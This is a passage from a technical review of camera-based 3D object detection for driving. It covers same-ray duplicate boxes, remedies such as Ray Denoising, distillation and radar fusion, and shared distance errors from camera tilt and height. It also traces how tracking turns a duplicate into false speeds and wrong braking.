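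p(x) = Γ(λ + μ)/(Γ(λ) × Γ(μ)) × x^(λ−1) × (1 − x)^(μ−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. (The paper prints a sum in the denominator where this product belongs.) Equal values of λ and μ treat both sides of the object alike, and λ = μ = 1 makes every distance in the range equally likely. A larger λ moves the queries behind the object.

Liu and colleagues varied each setting in short training runs of 24 epochs, or passes through the data. StreamPETR alone reached 39.1% mAP.

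| Setting | Values tried | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Radius k | 2 / 3 / 4 | 41.1% / 41.9% / 41.3% |
| Extra queries per object | 3 / 5 / 7 | 41.6% / 41.9% / 41.1% |
| Distribution (λ, μ) | (1, 1) / (7, 3) / (8, 2) / (9, 1) | 41.3% / 41.7% / 41.9% / 41.6% |

The uniform distribution alone brings 2.2 of the 2.8 points, so most of the benefit comes from simply placing false examples on the ray. The remaining 0.6 points come from adjusting the distribution, and differences of a few tenths of a point between single runs may be partly chance.

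For a car 4.5 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.5 high, the best radius is about 4 metres. The extra queries for the stopped car therefore lie between 26 and 34 metres, and with λ = 8 and μ = 2 about 98% of them are behind it. The method places no examples at 24 or 37 metres, where the troublesome copies are. What the detector learns from the examples may generalise to those copies, but the ablations do not test this. The radius depends on the object's size and not on its distance, although the ambiguity grows with distance. For a pedestrian, it is about 1.6 metres whether the pedestrian is 10 or 50 metres from the camera.

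Ray Denoising increased training time only from 7 hours to 7.5 and left the detector's speed unchanged at 10.4 frames per second. The gain was smaller in the full-length runs, at 1.9 points (from 45.0% to 46.9%), and was 1.4 points with a larger backbone.

### How much of the problem this solves

Liu and colleagues gained 5.4 points of mAP by deleting StreamPETR's same-ray duplicates, but they needed the labelled positions of the real objects to do it. No vehicle can run such a filter, but the result gives a rough upper limit on the possible gain from removing these duplicates.

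The trained method, Ray Denoising, gained 1.9 points, about a third of that. It may well have removed a smaller share of the duplicates, because it also placed the correct boxes better, with an average position error of 0.579 metres instead of 0.613, and that raises mAP too. However, copies that score far below the real boxes have little effect on mAP, so neither figure can be converted into a number of boxes. Both figures date from 2024 and describe one family of detectors.

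Later work and some work from the same period mostly try to give the detector better distance information. The gains below are comparable only within a row because the starting detectors differ.

| Remedy | Starting detector | mAP before | mAP after | Extra cost on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Denoising, short runs | StreamPETR | 39.1% | 41.9% | None |
| Depth supervision (3DPPE) | StreamPETR | 39.1% | 42.0% | About 5% slower |
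| Both together | StreamPETR | 39.1% | 43.9% | Depth network |
| Distillation (RayD3D) | BEVDet | 29.6% | 32.7% | None |
| Distillation (RayD3D) | BEVDepth4D | 36.4% | 39.3% | None |
| Radar fusion (CRAB) | BEVFormer with estimated depth | 40.1% | 49.9% | Radar |

Depth supervision trains part of the network to estimate the distance at each image location. Liu and colleagues found that one version, 3DPPE, did about as well as Ray Denoising. Combining the two methods added nearly 2 points more, so they seem to correct partly different mistakes.

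Distillation uses lidar only during training, so the vehicle does not need it. In *RayD3D*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) train a camera detector to imitate the bird's-eye-view features of a trained lidar detector. One loss pulls the camera feature at an object's true position towards the lidar feature there and pushes it away from five features elsewhere on the ray. The probability of choosing a point at distance x from the object is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), so closer points are chosen more often. A second loss copies lidar features more strongly on rays where the two detectors disagree about object positions. On the ray through the stopped car, the lidar features might peak only at 30 metres and the camera features at 24, 30 and 37, so that ray would get a large weight.

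The position of the false examples mattered here too. With the first loss alone, BEVDet's mAP rose from 29.6% to 31.8% when the false examples were points near the object, but only to about 30% when they were random points on the ray. Distillation also helped in simulated bad weather, but not enough to make the detector usable. In snow, BEVDet kept 24% of its normal NDS with distillation and 16% without it. Ding and colleagues did not count duplicates.

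Radar brings the largest gain because it measures distance, which the camera does not. CRAB, by Lee and colleagues, combines the radar's estimate of which distances are occupied with the camera's estimate of which parts of the image contain objects. Two queries on one ray then read different features if the radar has an echo at only one of their distances. This step alone raised mAP from 40.1% to 48.7%, and adding the radar's other measurements, such as speed, raised it to 49.9%. In the published examples, strings of boxes along a ray largely disappear. But radar points are sparse and include false echoes, and radar's poor angular resolution means it helps less with objects side by side than with objects one behind the other.

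Benchmark scores alone can't show which approach leaves the fewest duplicates. The camera-radar detector of Wu and colleagues reached 61.6% mAP on the nuScenes test scenes in April 2026. By September, PQR3D had reached 64.9% with cameras only, helped by a large image backbone. Ye and colleagues train it with ordinary denoising queries, shifted sideways and lengthwise within a box around the object, and no special examples along the ray. PQR3D's self-attention also gives less weight to queries that are farther apart, and the model learns how much less. That may make it harder for two boxes 6 metres apart on a ray to suppress each other, so it would be useful to count PQR3D's duplicates.

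### Two real cars on one ray

Many copies lie on the ray of a real object, so allowing only one box per ray would remove them, but it would also delete all but one of the real objects on that ray. Suppose the hidden car moves up and queues 1.5 metres behind the stopped one, so that the stopped car's centre is at 30 metres and the hidden car's is at 36. The detector reports both cars, with scores of 0.83 and 0.41 respectively, and adds a false copy at 24 metres with a score of 0.46. The table shows which boxes each rule keeps.

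| Rule | Boxes kept | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| NMS on the ground plane, limit 0.3 | 24, 30 and 36 m | Keeps the copy |
| Confidence threshold of 0.47 | 30 m | Loses a real car |
| Only the nearest box on a ray | 24 m | Loses both real cars and keeps the copy |
| Only the highest-scoring box on a ray | 30 m | Loses a real car |
| NMS in the image, limit 0.65 | 24 and 30 m | Loses a real car and keeps the copy |
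| Delete only copies in front of a visible car | 30 and 36 m | None |

NMS in the image fails here because the cars' relative apparent size depends on the ratio of their distances. If each car is treated as a flat rectangle and the camera is level with the roofs, the smaller rectangle lies inside the larger. The copy at 24 metres then has an IoU of (24/30)² = 0.64 with the stopped car at 30 metres, while the real car at 36 metres has an IoU of (30/36)² = 0.69 with it. Any IoU threshold low enough to remove the copy would therefore also treat the real car as a duplicate.

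Although the vehicle has to stop for the front car anyway, losing the rear one can be dangerous. The planner might decide to overtake, and the space from 33 metres onwards would look free for moving back into the lane. The rule can keep deleting the second car even after it comes into view as the vehicle pulls out. From a lane 3.5 metres to the side, the directions to the two cars differ by only about 1 degree at the original distance. If the rule treats boxes within 2 degrees as being on one ray, it keeps deleting the second car until the vehicle is about 21 metres from the first. A rule that ignores class would also delete a pedestrian standing behind a parked van.

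Training can also teach a detector to miss real objects. Zhang and colleagues warn that under their loss, two objects on one ray may become negative examples for each other, which could be one reason their detector misses the rear one. Ray Denoising carries the same risk at short range. If two people walk a metre apart along a ray, a query trained to report nothing can land on the second person. Liu and colleagues show pictures in which their detector still finds heavily hidden objects on a shared ray, but they give no recall figure for such objects. Skipping negative examples that fall on another labelled object can reduce the risk in both methods.

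The last rule in the table relies on a real car in front blocking the view of the one behind. The rule works only for boxes big enough to hide what is behind them, since a traffic cone at 24 metres would leave most of the car visible. It also needs a reliable way to tell that the farther car is unobstructed. Boxes behind an object should stay in the list, perhaps until the tracker has seen them in several frames. A false box there usually does little harm, because the vehicle already has to slow down for the object in front.

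### Checks after any change

Retraining changes the scores, so the planner's threshold has to be reset before comparing the old and new detectors. If a training loss lowers the hidden car's score from 0.41 to 0.28, a threshold of 0.3 now removes the car, and the new detector appears to have fewer duplicates partly because it reports fewer objects. A fairer test is to set thresholds that give both detectors the same overall recall, then count the duplicates of each type.

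This test should use scenes that were not used to choose settings such as scaling factors or overlap limits. Some should be at night or in bad weather, when distance estimates are worse. It is also worth comparing the position error before and after filtering for objects that had duplicates, because a filter that keeps the higher-scoring box may discard the more accurately placed one.

The most important check is recall in dense traffic. Most objects have no close neighbour, so overall recall can stay high even when many of those that do are wrongly removed. An evaluation should report recall separately for objects behind a nearer object on almost the same camera ray (within about 2 degrees and 10 metres of it), and for pedestrians or cyclists less than a metre apart.

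Suppose the test scenes contain 20,000 objects, of which 1,000 share a camera ray with a nearer one, and the old detector found 600 of those 1,000. The new detector misses 40 of the 600 but finds 22 that the old one missed, a net loss of 18. Recall in this group falls from 60% to 58.2%, but overall recall falls by only 0.09 points, which a slight improvement elsewhere would offset. If the 62 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, a difference of 18 or more in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But objects in the same traffic queue are not independent, so evaluators should trace the 40 missed objects back to their scenes. If most of them come from one traffic jam, the result is not reliable until the test includes more traffic jams.

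## Finding errors that many objects share

Braking tilts a vehicle's cameras down and moves every object up in the image, so a detector that assumes a level camera places all of them too far away. The procedure for counting duplicates would list each misplaced box as a separate error, although all the errors have the same cause.

### One tilt, many wrong distances

On flat ground, a camera at height h sees the point where an object at distance d touches the road at an angle θ below the horizontal, with tan θ = h/d. If the camera points down by an extra angle δ that the software doesn't know about, the software computes the distance as

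d′ = h / tan(θ − δ)

For a camera 1.5 metres up and an error of half a degree, this gives:

| True distance | Camera tilted down by 0.5° | Camera tilted up by 0.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10.6 m | 9.4 m |
| 30 m | 36.4 m | 25.5 m |
| 50 m | 70.5 m | 38.7 m |

All objects move in the same direction, and distant objects move much further. Half a degree is only about 11 pixels in the nuScenes front camera.

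For small angles, the formula simplifies to 1/d′ ≈ 1/d − δ/h, with δ in radians. The error in 1/distance is therefore the same for every object, here about 0.0058 per metre. Multiplying this error by the camera height gives the tilt, so each labelled object provides a separate estimate. If the estimates from one frame agree, pitch is the likely cause.

A network can also judge distance by an object's size, or find the horizon and correct for the camera's tilt. To test which clue a network relies on, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into KITTI images and ran MonoDepth, which estimates a depth for every pixel of a single image. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, as if it were farther away, the estimated distance grew almost as it should. When they shrank the car but kept its wheels at the same height in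 the image, the estimate did not change.

MonoDepth only partly corrected for tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images at different heights to imitate tilts of up to 2 or 3 degrees, and the horizon in the estimated depth map moved by 71% of the true shift. With the small natural tilts in KITTI, it moved by 60%. If a detector corrected for tilt equally well, a tilt of 0.5 degrees would have the same effect as an uncorrected tilt of 0.15 to 0.2 degrees. An object at 30 metres would appear at about 32 metres, and one at 50 metres would appear at about 55 to 57 metres. These errors are far smaller than those in the table above, but every object would still share them. The experiments cover one network and one dataset.

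Later work found a similar weakness in 3D detectors. In *Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2021) randomly tilted KITTI images in pitch and roll, with a standard deviation of 1 (presumably degrees). SMOKE, a single-image detector, still found the cars but put them in the wrong place. Its average precision fell from 72.8% to 35.1% in 3D, but only from 99.1% to 98.1% for boxes drawn in the image.

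### Other causes and their patterns

A change in **camera height** scales all estimated distances by the same factor. If the camera is mounted higher than it was in training, the points where objects touch the ground appear lower in the image, so the objects seem nearer. If a detector trained at 1.5 metres judged distance only by these contact points and ran at 1.8 metres, it would estimate distances of 10, 30 and 50 metres as 8.3, 25 and 41.7 metres.

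In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how changing the camera's height affects GUP Net, a single-image detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. At the training height, its average distance error was 0.03 metres. With the camera 0.76 metres higher, it placed objects 0.63 metres too near on average, and with the camera 0.70 metres lower, 0.53 metres too far. Average precision, under a strict overlap rule, fell from 53.8% to 7.2% with the higher camera and 9.5% with the lower one. Replacing the estimated depths with the true ones raised it to 39.0% and 34.8% respectively, more than correcting any other single quantity did.

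Kumar and colleagues propose averaging the detector's depth estimate with one computed from the ground plane. In their tests, the two estimates erred in opposite directions. Their proof that the ground-plane estimate errs in the opposite direction omits a term about as large as the one it keeps. With both terms included, the ground-plane estimate is exact on flat ground if it uses the correct new camera height. The trend they observed probably has another cause, such as errors in locating the bottom of the object.

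**A sloping road** has no effect while the vehicle and the objects are on the same slope, but a change in gradient causes errors. A road that begins to climb at 0.9% immediately in front of the vehicle has the same effect as a downward tilt of 0.5 degrees. If the climb begins 20 metres ahead, an object at 10 metres still appears at 10 metres, while objects at 30 and 50 metres appear to be at about 32 and 61 metres.

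**Calibration errors** in one camera's direction affect only the objects that camera sees. A camera turned sideways by 0.5 degrees shifts them all to the same side, by 0.26 metres at a distance of 30 metres and 0.44 metres at 50. Where its view overlaps with a neighbouring camera's, the two cameras then give different positions for the same object.

When a detector estimates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between frames, the same position error causes a larger speed error at a higher frame rate. A random shift of 5 centimetres between frames looks like 0.1 metres per second at two frames a second and 0.5 metres per second at ten.

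Glare and rain are more likely to make a detector miss several objects together than to shift their positions. A low sun or a drop on the lens can lower the confidence scores of all objects in one part of the image, so that several fall below the threshold at once. Distance estimates may also get worse. MonoDepth relied heavily on the dark edge under an object, and van Dijk and de Croon made it detect a fridge and a dog it had missed by adding a shadow beneath them. On a wet, reflective road, that edge may be weak under every car. BEVDet lost most of its NDS in simulated snow, but we can't tell from an average score whether the objects disappeared together.

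**Scene context** can cause neighbouring objects to share errors. In *Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors estimate an object's depth partly from the surrounding scene and adjacent objects. They also argue that detectors overfit because training always shows the same objects in the same places from the same camera angle. If a detector misjudges the heading of cars in a parked row and uses them to infer the heading of a half-hidden car beside them, it would repeat the error on that car.

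In one study, researchers cut objects out of the training images, inserted them elsewhere and tilted the virtual camera by up to 2 degrees. Moving the objects raised the average precision of MonoDLE, a single-image detector, from 12.8% to 19.0% on KITTI, and altering the camera as well raised it to 20.4%. This suggests that the original training had made the detector rely on familiar surroundings. The evidence for shared errors is indirect, because the study did not measure whether errors agree across a row of objects.

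Each cause leaves a different pattern, and replaying recorded frames with one thing changed can confirm it.

| Suspected cause | Pattern in the errors | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Same error in 1/distance across a frame | Shift the image up or down |
| Camera height | Same percentage error in distance, in every frame | Compare vehicles with different mounting heights |
| Change of gradient | Errors only beyond the change | Compare with a height map of the road |
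| Direction of one camera | Same angular error for that camera's objects | Compare two cameras where they overlap |
| Frame rate | False speeds for parked cars | Replay the drive at the training rate |
| Glare or rain | Low scores in one part of the image | Add synthetic glare to clear frames |
| Parked row | Neighbours turned or shifted alike | Erase one car and see whether the others move |

### Splitting an error into a frame part and an object part

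The measurement needs signed errors, such as +2 metres for "too far" and −2 for "too near". Absolute errors hide a common direction. For object j in frame i, write the error as

e_ij = m + f_i + o_ij

where m is the average over all frames, f_i is the part that all objects in frame i have in common, and o_ij is the part specific to the object. If the frame and object parts are independent, the total variance is s² = Var(f) + Var(o). The intraclass correlation is the frame's share of it:

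r = Var(f) / [Var(f) + Var(o)]

It is 0 if the objects in a frame err independently and 1 if they all have the same error.

Suppose three frames each contain four cars about 20 metres away, with these invented errors in distance:

| Frame | Errors (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | +6, +9, +4, +9 | +7 |
| Accelerating | −5, −2, −6, −3 | −4 |
| Steady speed | 0, +3, −2, −1 | 0 |

The variance of the three means is 31. Multiplied by the four cars per frame, it gives the between-frame mean square, B = 124. The average variance within a frame is W = 4.67. The estimate for n objects per frame is then

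r = (B − W) / [B + (n − 1)W] = (124 − 4.67) / (124 + 3 × 4.67) ≈ 0.86

Most of the variation in this example is between frames. A real estimate needs hundreds of frames from many drives, and a mixed-effects model if the number of objects varies from frame to frame.

A pitch error of half a degree shifts the estimated position of an object at 10 metres by 0.6 metres and one at 50 metres by 20 metres, so the errors would seem unrelated if measured in metres. The error in 1/distance is a better measure when looking for pitch errors, and the percentage error is better when looking for a wrong camera height.

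Matching can also hide the effect. With a 2-metre limit, the tilted camera's boxes for objects at 30 and 50 metres match nothing and drop out of the calculation, leaving only nearby objects, whose errors are small. Matching should therefore use direction or image overlap, as in the count of duplicates, with a generous distance limit.

When errors are grouped by frame, a constant error does not affect r. If the camera is mounted too high for its detector, for example, every frame has the same bias, which becomes part of m. r can therefore be near zero even for a badly calibrated vehicle. Grouping the errors by vehicle, day or camera reveals such causes, and the results should always include m.

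### Why large test sets can mislead

Averaging over many objects reduces the object part of the error but not the frame part. For n objects in one frame, the variance of their mean error around m is

Var(f) + Var(o)/n = s²r + s²(1 − r)/n = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

With s = 2 metres, n = 20 and r = 0.3, the variance is 4 × 6.7/20 = 1.34, so the standard deviation is 1.16 metres. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.45 metres. The 20 objects give about as much information about the average error as three objects with independent errors, and even a million objects would only reduce the standard deviation to about 1.10 metres.

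The same factor applies to a whole test. Suppose 1,000 independent frames contain 20,000 objects, and a detector places them 4 centimetres too far away on average. Treating the objects as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 centimetres, so a bias this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The correct standard error is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times as large, or 3.7 centimetres, which raises that probability to 27%.

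In practice the frames are not independent either, since consecutive frames show the same cars from the same camera. A safer method is to resample whole drives, recalculate the result each time and use the spread as the uncertainty. When two detectors run on the same frames, the calculation should use the difference between their errors, because a tilt that affects both equally cancels out. (The same correlation makes it more likely that a detector misses several objects together.)

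### Released detectors on new vehicles

Moving a detector to another vehicle changes the camera height, lens and frame rate at once. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran detectors with published weights on three rigs with one, four and five cameras. Two of the detectors, StreamPETR and Sparse4D v3, had been trained on nuScenes. Sparse4D v3 projects candidate boxes into the images to collect features. The third detector was a StreamPETR model from Autoware, an open-source driving system, trained on yet another rig. The cameras on the test rigs sat about 0.2 to 0.3 metres higher than the nuScenes cameras, had a wider view than most of them and recorded 10 frames a second instead of the 2 used in training.

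StreamPETR scored only 0.041 mAP for vehicles on the five-camera rig, even though it received the correct calibration. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues changed one input at a time and kept the model's weights fixed.

They first fed StreamPETR noise and camera images scrambled to remove any layout. The average features still varied with the image row, so part of what the model computes depends on a pixel's height in the image, regardless of what the pixel shows. They then stretched this pattern below the horizon by the ratio of the old and new camera heights. On the one-camera rig, the median ratio of predicted to true distance for vehicles within 10 metres rose from 0.92 to 0.95. At 0.92, a car 8 metres away typically appears about 0.6 metres too near. If StreamPETR judged distance only by where a vehicle touches the road in the image, the ratio would be 0.84 to 0.89 for these camera heights.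 It therefore seems to rely only partly on vertical position, much as MonoDepth corrected only partly for tilt.

Sparse4D implicitly encoded the camera height in the numerical code for each candidate box. Adjusting the height there raised the ratio from 0.94 to 0.98.

Sparse4D also estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres per second for parked vehicles at 10 frames a second. This false speed disappeared when the model updated its memory only twice a second. When Zhu and colleagues kept that slower rate but labelled the frames as 0.1 seconds apart, the false speed returned, at 1.90 metres per second. The cause was therefore the time interval, not the images. But a median speed has no direction, so the result does not show whether the parked cars all seemed to move the same way.

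The three corrections need no labels or retraining. One redraws the new images as the original cameras would have recorded them, one adjusts the height pattern, and one updates the memory at the original interval while still producing boxes for every frame. The table shows vehicle mAP after Zhu and colleagues added each correction in turn.

| Setting | StreamPETR, one camera | StreamPETR, five cameras | Sparse4D, one camera |
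|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.392 |
| + camera view | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| + camera height | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.467 |
| + memory interval | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.467 |

Autoware's model improved from 0.204 to 0.477 on the five-camera rig. The corrections also helped detectors trained on nuScenes when they were tested on other public datasets. On Waymo, whose cameras sit 0.75 metres higher, StreamPETR rose from 0.224 to 0.375 and Sparse4D from 0.345 to 0.502, measured by a version of NDS without velocity and attributes. On Lyft, StreamPETR rose from 0.215 to 0.507 and Sparse4D from 0.355 to 0.628. Most of the gain on Lyft came from moving the optical centre of the images to its row in the training images, which again suggests that vertical position matters. Retraining can still do better. A grid-based detector trained on synthesised views scored 0.513 on Waymo.

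To see the effect on driving, Zhu and colleagues gave the detections to two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner, and simulated 16 seconds of driving from many points of a recorded drive. The table gives the share of runs in which the vehicle was at fault in a collision.

| Source of the objects | PDM-Closed, released | PDM-Closed, corrected | Diffusion Planner, released | Diffusion Planner, corrected |
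|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 25.8% | 15.2% | 38.3% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D | 17.0% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's StreamPETR | 19.9% | 12.7% | 26.9% | 27.2% |
| True objects | 6.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 29.5% |

With PDM-Closed, the corrections removed 56% of StreamPETR's collisions in excess of those with true objects, 55% of the Autoware model's and 18% of Sparse4D's. The share of runs without a failure rose from 71.4% to 79.9% for StreamPETR, from 76.3% to 82.4% for the Autoware model and only from 79.9% to 80.5% for Sparse4D. With true objects, it was 89.7%. Runs that left the road became slightly more common with all three detectors.

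The results for Diffusion Planner are harder to interpret. It crashed more often with true objects than with corrected detections from any of the three detectors, so its own mistakes must account for many of the collisions. The runs start one second apart and last 16 seconds, so neighbouring runs contain much of the same traffic. A difference of a few points is therefore weaker evidence than the number of runs would suggest.

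The study also found a repeated bias in a planner that works directly from camera images. After training on human driving, its first planned movement was 0.64 metres per second faster than the current speed, up from 0.18 before. Further training that scored whole planned trajectories left the bias at 0.70. The vehicle carries out only the first part of each plan before replanning, so it adds the same error each time, and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2% in 90 simulated events of 4 seconds. Training on what the vehicle would carry out, with a reward for human-like speed changes, brought the bias to −0.07 metres per second and collisions to 1.9%. The success rate reached 95.2%, compared with 82.2% for the planner as released.

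### What the shared bias does and does not explain

Camera height biases the distance estimates, but this bias accounts for little of the poor detection scores. Correcting it added 0.007 mAP for StreamPETR on five cameras and 0.032 on one, while redrawing the images and fixing the memory interval each added about 0.16 to 0.23. These gains depend on the order of the corrections, and the height correction might add more once the memory works properly. The height correction also left some of the bias in place, since StreamPETR's ratio only reached 0.95.

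A wrong lens can also cause a shared error in distance, because a car looks smaller through a wider lens, as if it were farther away. But a score of 0.014 or 0.041 means the detector hardly works, and a common shift along the rays is unlikely to fully explain that. Zhu and colleagues report the distance ratio only for redrawn images, and only for vehicles that matched a box.

The simulation applied all corrections together, so the drop in collision rate from 25.8% to 15.2% could come from better distances, fewer false speeds or finding more vehicles. Separating these effects would require runs with one correction at a time, or a run with true objects all moved 8% nearer. Even with corrected detections, PDM-Closed crashed in 6 to 8 more runs per hundred than with true objects. Missed vehicles, duplicates and ordinary position errors are possible causes of this remaining gap.

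### Choosing a remedy

If the error is constant or changes over days, for example because a mount has slipped, the natural remedy is online calibration, which estimates the camera's position and direction while the vehicle drives. If the detector relies on contact points and the camera is 1.5 metres up, the pitch angle must be correct to within 0.07 degrees to keep the distance error at 50 metres below 2 metres. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, note that online calibration methods generally align the camera with lidar or another sensor, and that any remaining error passes into the detector. The R2R results also show that correct calibration doesn't remove biases the model learned from its old cameras.

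Pitch from braking and bumps changes within a fraction of a second, too fast for a calibration that averages over minutes. Zhou and colleagues' MonoEF instead estimates the tilt from each image. It finds the horizon, whose slope gives the roll, and the vanishing point, whose height gives the pitch. A second network then converts the image features to those a level camera would have produced, and the software rotates the resulting boxes back. Under the random tilts that halved SMOKE's score, MonoEF's score fell only from 72.8% to 70.9%. The gains on recorded drives were smaller. Scores rose from 35.0% to 41.8% on a single KITTI sequence, and from 23.5% to 26.1% across several sequences in which the camera's starting position varied. On nuScenes, the average position error for cars fell from 0.73 to 0.56 metres.

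BEVFormer uses calibration data to calculate where in each image to read features, and NCGR is designed to compensate when those data are wrong. For each grid cell and camera, a small network shifts the calculated position before the detector reads the features. Pan and colleagues tested NCGR by rotating five of the six cameras separately, by up to 15 degrees on each axis, with new angles for every frame. NCGR reached 39.7% NDS, compared with 28.0% for BEVFormer and 33.2% for CAPE, a detector designed to depend less on calibration. With rotations of up to 3 degrees, which are closer to a normal fault, CAPE scored highest at 49.7%, followed by NCGR at 49.0% and BEVFormer at 47.2%.

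Much of NCGR's advantage may come from training with disturbed calibration, which the other two did not have. NCGR still scored 34.3% with its shifts switched off. The test changed only the calibration data, not the images, so the images alone cannot show which camera's calibration is wrong. The test is also a poor model of braking, which tilts all cameras together.

*RECO* (Du, He and Lu, 2026) corrects for errors in a roadside camera's angle and height, and has not been tested on vehicles. It estimates one correction for nearby objects and another for distant ones, then blends them. All detectors were trained with random sideways camera turns with a standard deviation of 0.5 (presumably degrees), then tested with a constant turn. At a turn of 1, RECO detected cars with an average precision of 70.1%, compared with 51.4% for BEVHeight, a roadside detector without correction. At a turn of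 2, the scores were 44.4% and 10.3%. Results for height errors were mixed. With the camera's height shifted by −1 (presumably metres), RECO scored 37.4% and the newer BEVHeight++ scored 42.5%.

In RECO's tests, a single learned correction scored 33% even without a lasting turn, half the score with no correction. But a rigid camera has only one true position, so one exact correction should be enough. The need for two corrections may therefore come more from how the network learns than from the geometry.

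The scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Disturbance | Score without | Score with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoEF | Random pitch and roll | 35.1% AP | 70.9% AP | Retraining |
| NCGR | Five cameras, up to 3° per axis | 47.2% NDS | 49.0% NDS | Retraining, 6% more time per frame |
| NCGR | Five cameras, up to 15° per axis | 28.0% NDS | 39.7% NDS | Same |
| RECO | Lasting sideways turn of 1 | 51.4% AP | 70.1% AP | Retraining, 11% fewer frames per second |
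| R2R corrections | New five-camera rig | 0.041 mAP | 0.420 mAP | No retraining |

For a detector on a new vehicle, the R2R corrections are the obvious place to start because they take little effort and the gain is large. For tilt while driving, MonoEF has the most relevant evidence, although it dates from 2021 and comes from single-camera detectors. The tests of MonoEF, NCGR and RECO report benchmark scores or unsigned errors, which can improve while a common bias remains. An engineer who adopts one of these methods should therefore recalculate m and r on the same drives, separately for frames during braking and at steady speed.

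## Following an error through tracking to braking and steering

Detections pass through the tracker before they affect braking, and the tracker can filter an error out, let it persist, or turn a position error into a speed error. An engineer therefore can't tell how hard the vehicle will brake from a duplicate count or a measured bias alone.

### The braking that an object demands

Suppose a vehicle approaches a falsely reported object at range R. Their closing speed is v_ego − v_FP, the vehicle's speed minus the object's. During the delay t between image and brakes, the gap shrinks by (v_ego − v_FP) × t. Constant braking a then removes the closing speed over a distance of (v_ego − v_FP)²/(2a). If this distance equals the remaining gap, the result is the formula that Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous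 Driving*:

a = (v_ego − v_FP)² / (2(R − (v_ego − v_FP) × t))

At 15 m/s, with a falsely detected stationary car 40 metres ahead and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration is 225/(2 × 35.5) ≈ 3.2 m/s². R is measured between the cars' centres, so allowing for two cars that are each 4.5 metres long raises the required deceleration to about 3.6 m/s². The formula also applies to real objects that keep a constant speed.

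### One duplicate, frame by frame

AB3DMOT (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *3D Multi-Object Tracking*) is a simple and widely used tracker. Like many trackers, it predicts each object's position and pairs the prediction with a new box. A Kalman filter then averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. Every new track starts with a velocity of zero.

Suppose a similar tracker runs at ten frames a second in a vehicle driving at 15 m/s. A stopped car is 40 metres ahead, and the detector adds a copy at 80% of its distance. A low score can be enough to start a track for the copy. *CC-3DT* (2022), a camera-based tracker, starts tracks from scores of 0.1 with DETR3D and 0.2 with BEVFormer. The tracker in this invented example confirms an object at its third box and deletes it at its second miss. Each update closes half the gap between predicted and measured position, and changes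 the estimated velocity by a tenth of that gap divided by the time between frames. To simplify the arithmetic, the vehicle keeps a constant speed.

| Time | Boxes reported | What the tracker does | Braking needed for the real car | Braking for the tracked objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Car 40 m, copy 32 m | Continues track A for the car, starts track B for the copy | 3.2 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
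| 0.1 s | Car 38.5 m, copy 30.8 m | Updates both | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 s | Car 37 m, copy 29.6 m | Confirms B, so the planner receives two cars | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 s | Copy 28.4 m | Finds no box for A | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 s | Copy 27.2 m | Deletes A | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 s | Car 32.5 m | Gives the car's box to B | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The copy gets a false velocity even before the swap. Because it stays at 80% of the car's distance, it comes closer at only 12 m/s, so its estimated velocity gradually shifts to 3 m/s in the direction of a car driving away. A copy that appeared at 37 metres when the car was at 30 metres would seem to approach at 3.5 m/s, like oncoming traffic.

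At 0.5 seconds, the tracker assigns the real car's box to B, the duplicate's track. The box is 6.8 metres beyond B's predicted position, and the tracker treats this difference as motion, so it estimates that the stopped car is driving away at 8.4 m/s. If the duplicate does not reappear, this false speed takes about 0.9 seconds to fall below 3 m/s, during which the approaching vehicle travels 13.5 metres. The swap removed 3.2 m/s² of necessary braking, compared with the at most 0.6 m/s² of unnecessary braking that the duplicate had added.

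A stricter limit on pairing would prevent the swap. On nuScenes, Weng and colleagues accept pairs up to 10 metres apart. *SimpleTrack*, by Pang, Li and Wang (2021), uses an overlap measure that also ranks boxes that do not touch, and its limit lets two aligned 4.5-metre cars pair up to 13.5 metres apart. On KITTI, AB3DMOT requires cars to overlap slightly, so B could not pair with the real car's box. But the tracker would then have to start a new track for the car, and the planner would have to wait another 0.2 seconds for it.

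Plausibility checks are a better defence. The monitor that Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* flags objects whose acceleration is physically unrealistic. B's change of speed implies an acceleration of 68 m/s², far more than any car can manage. Filters based on overlap do less here because copies 8 metres apart don't overlap. Pang and colleagues used such a filter, applying stricter NMS before tracking, to cut identity switches on nuScenes from 557 to 519. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker* removes the younger of two tracks whose IoU exceeds 0.1. With its default track lifetime of one second, a copy's track could persist for another 15 metres of driving after the copy vanishes.

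### A group of cars placed too far away

If there are no duplicates but the detector places every car at k times its true distance, the tracker's closing speeds are also k times too high once the velocities have settled, and the formula gives exactly k times the correct braking. With k = 1.1, stationary cars seem to roll towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, and the vehicle brakes 10% harder than it should. If the tracker correctly treats the cars as stationary, or has only just started their tracks, the vehicle brakes too gently instead. For a car at 40 metres, the formula then gives 2.8 m/s² instead of 3.2.

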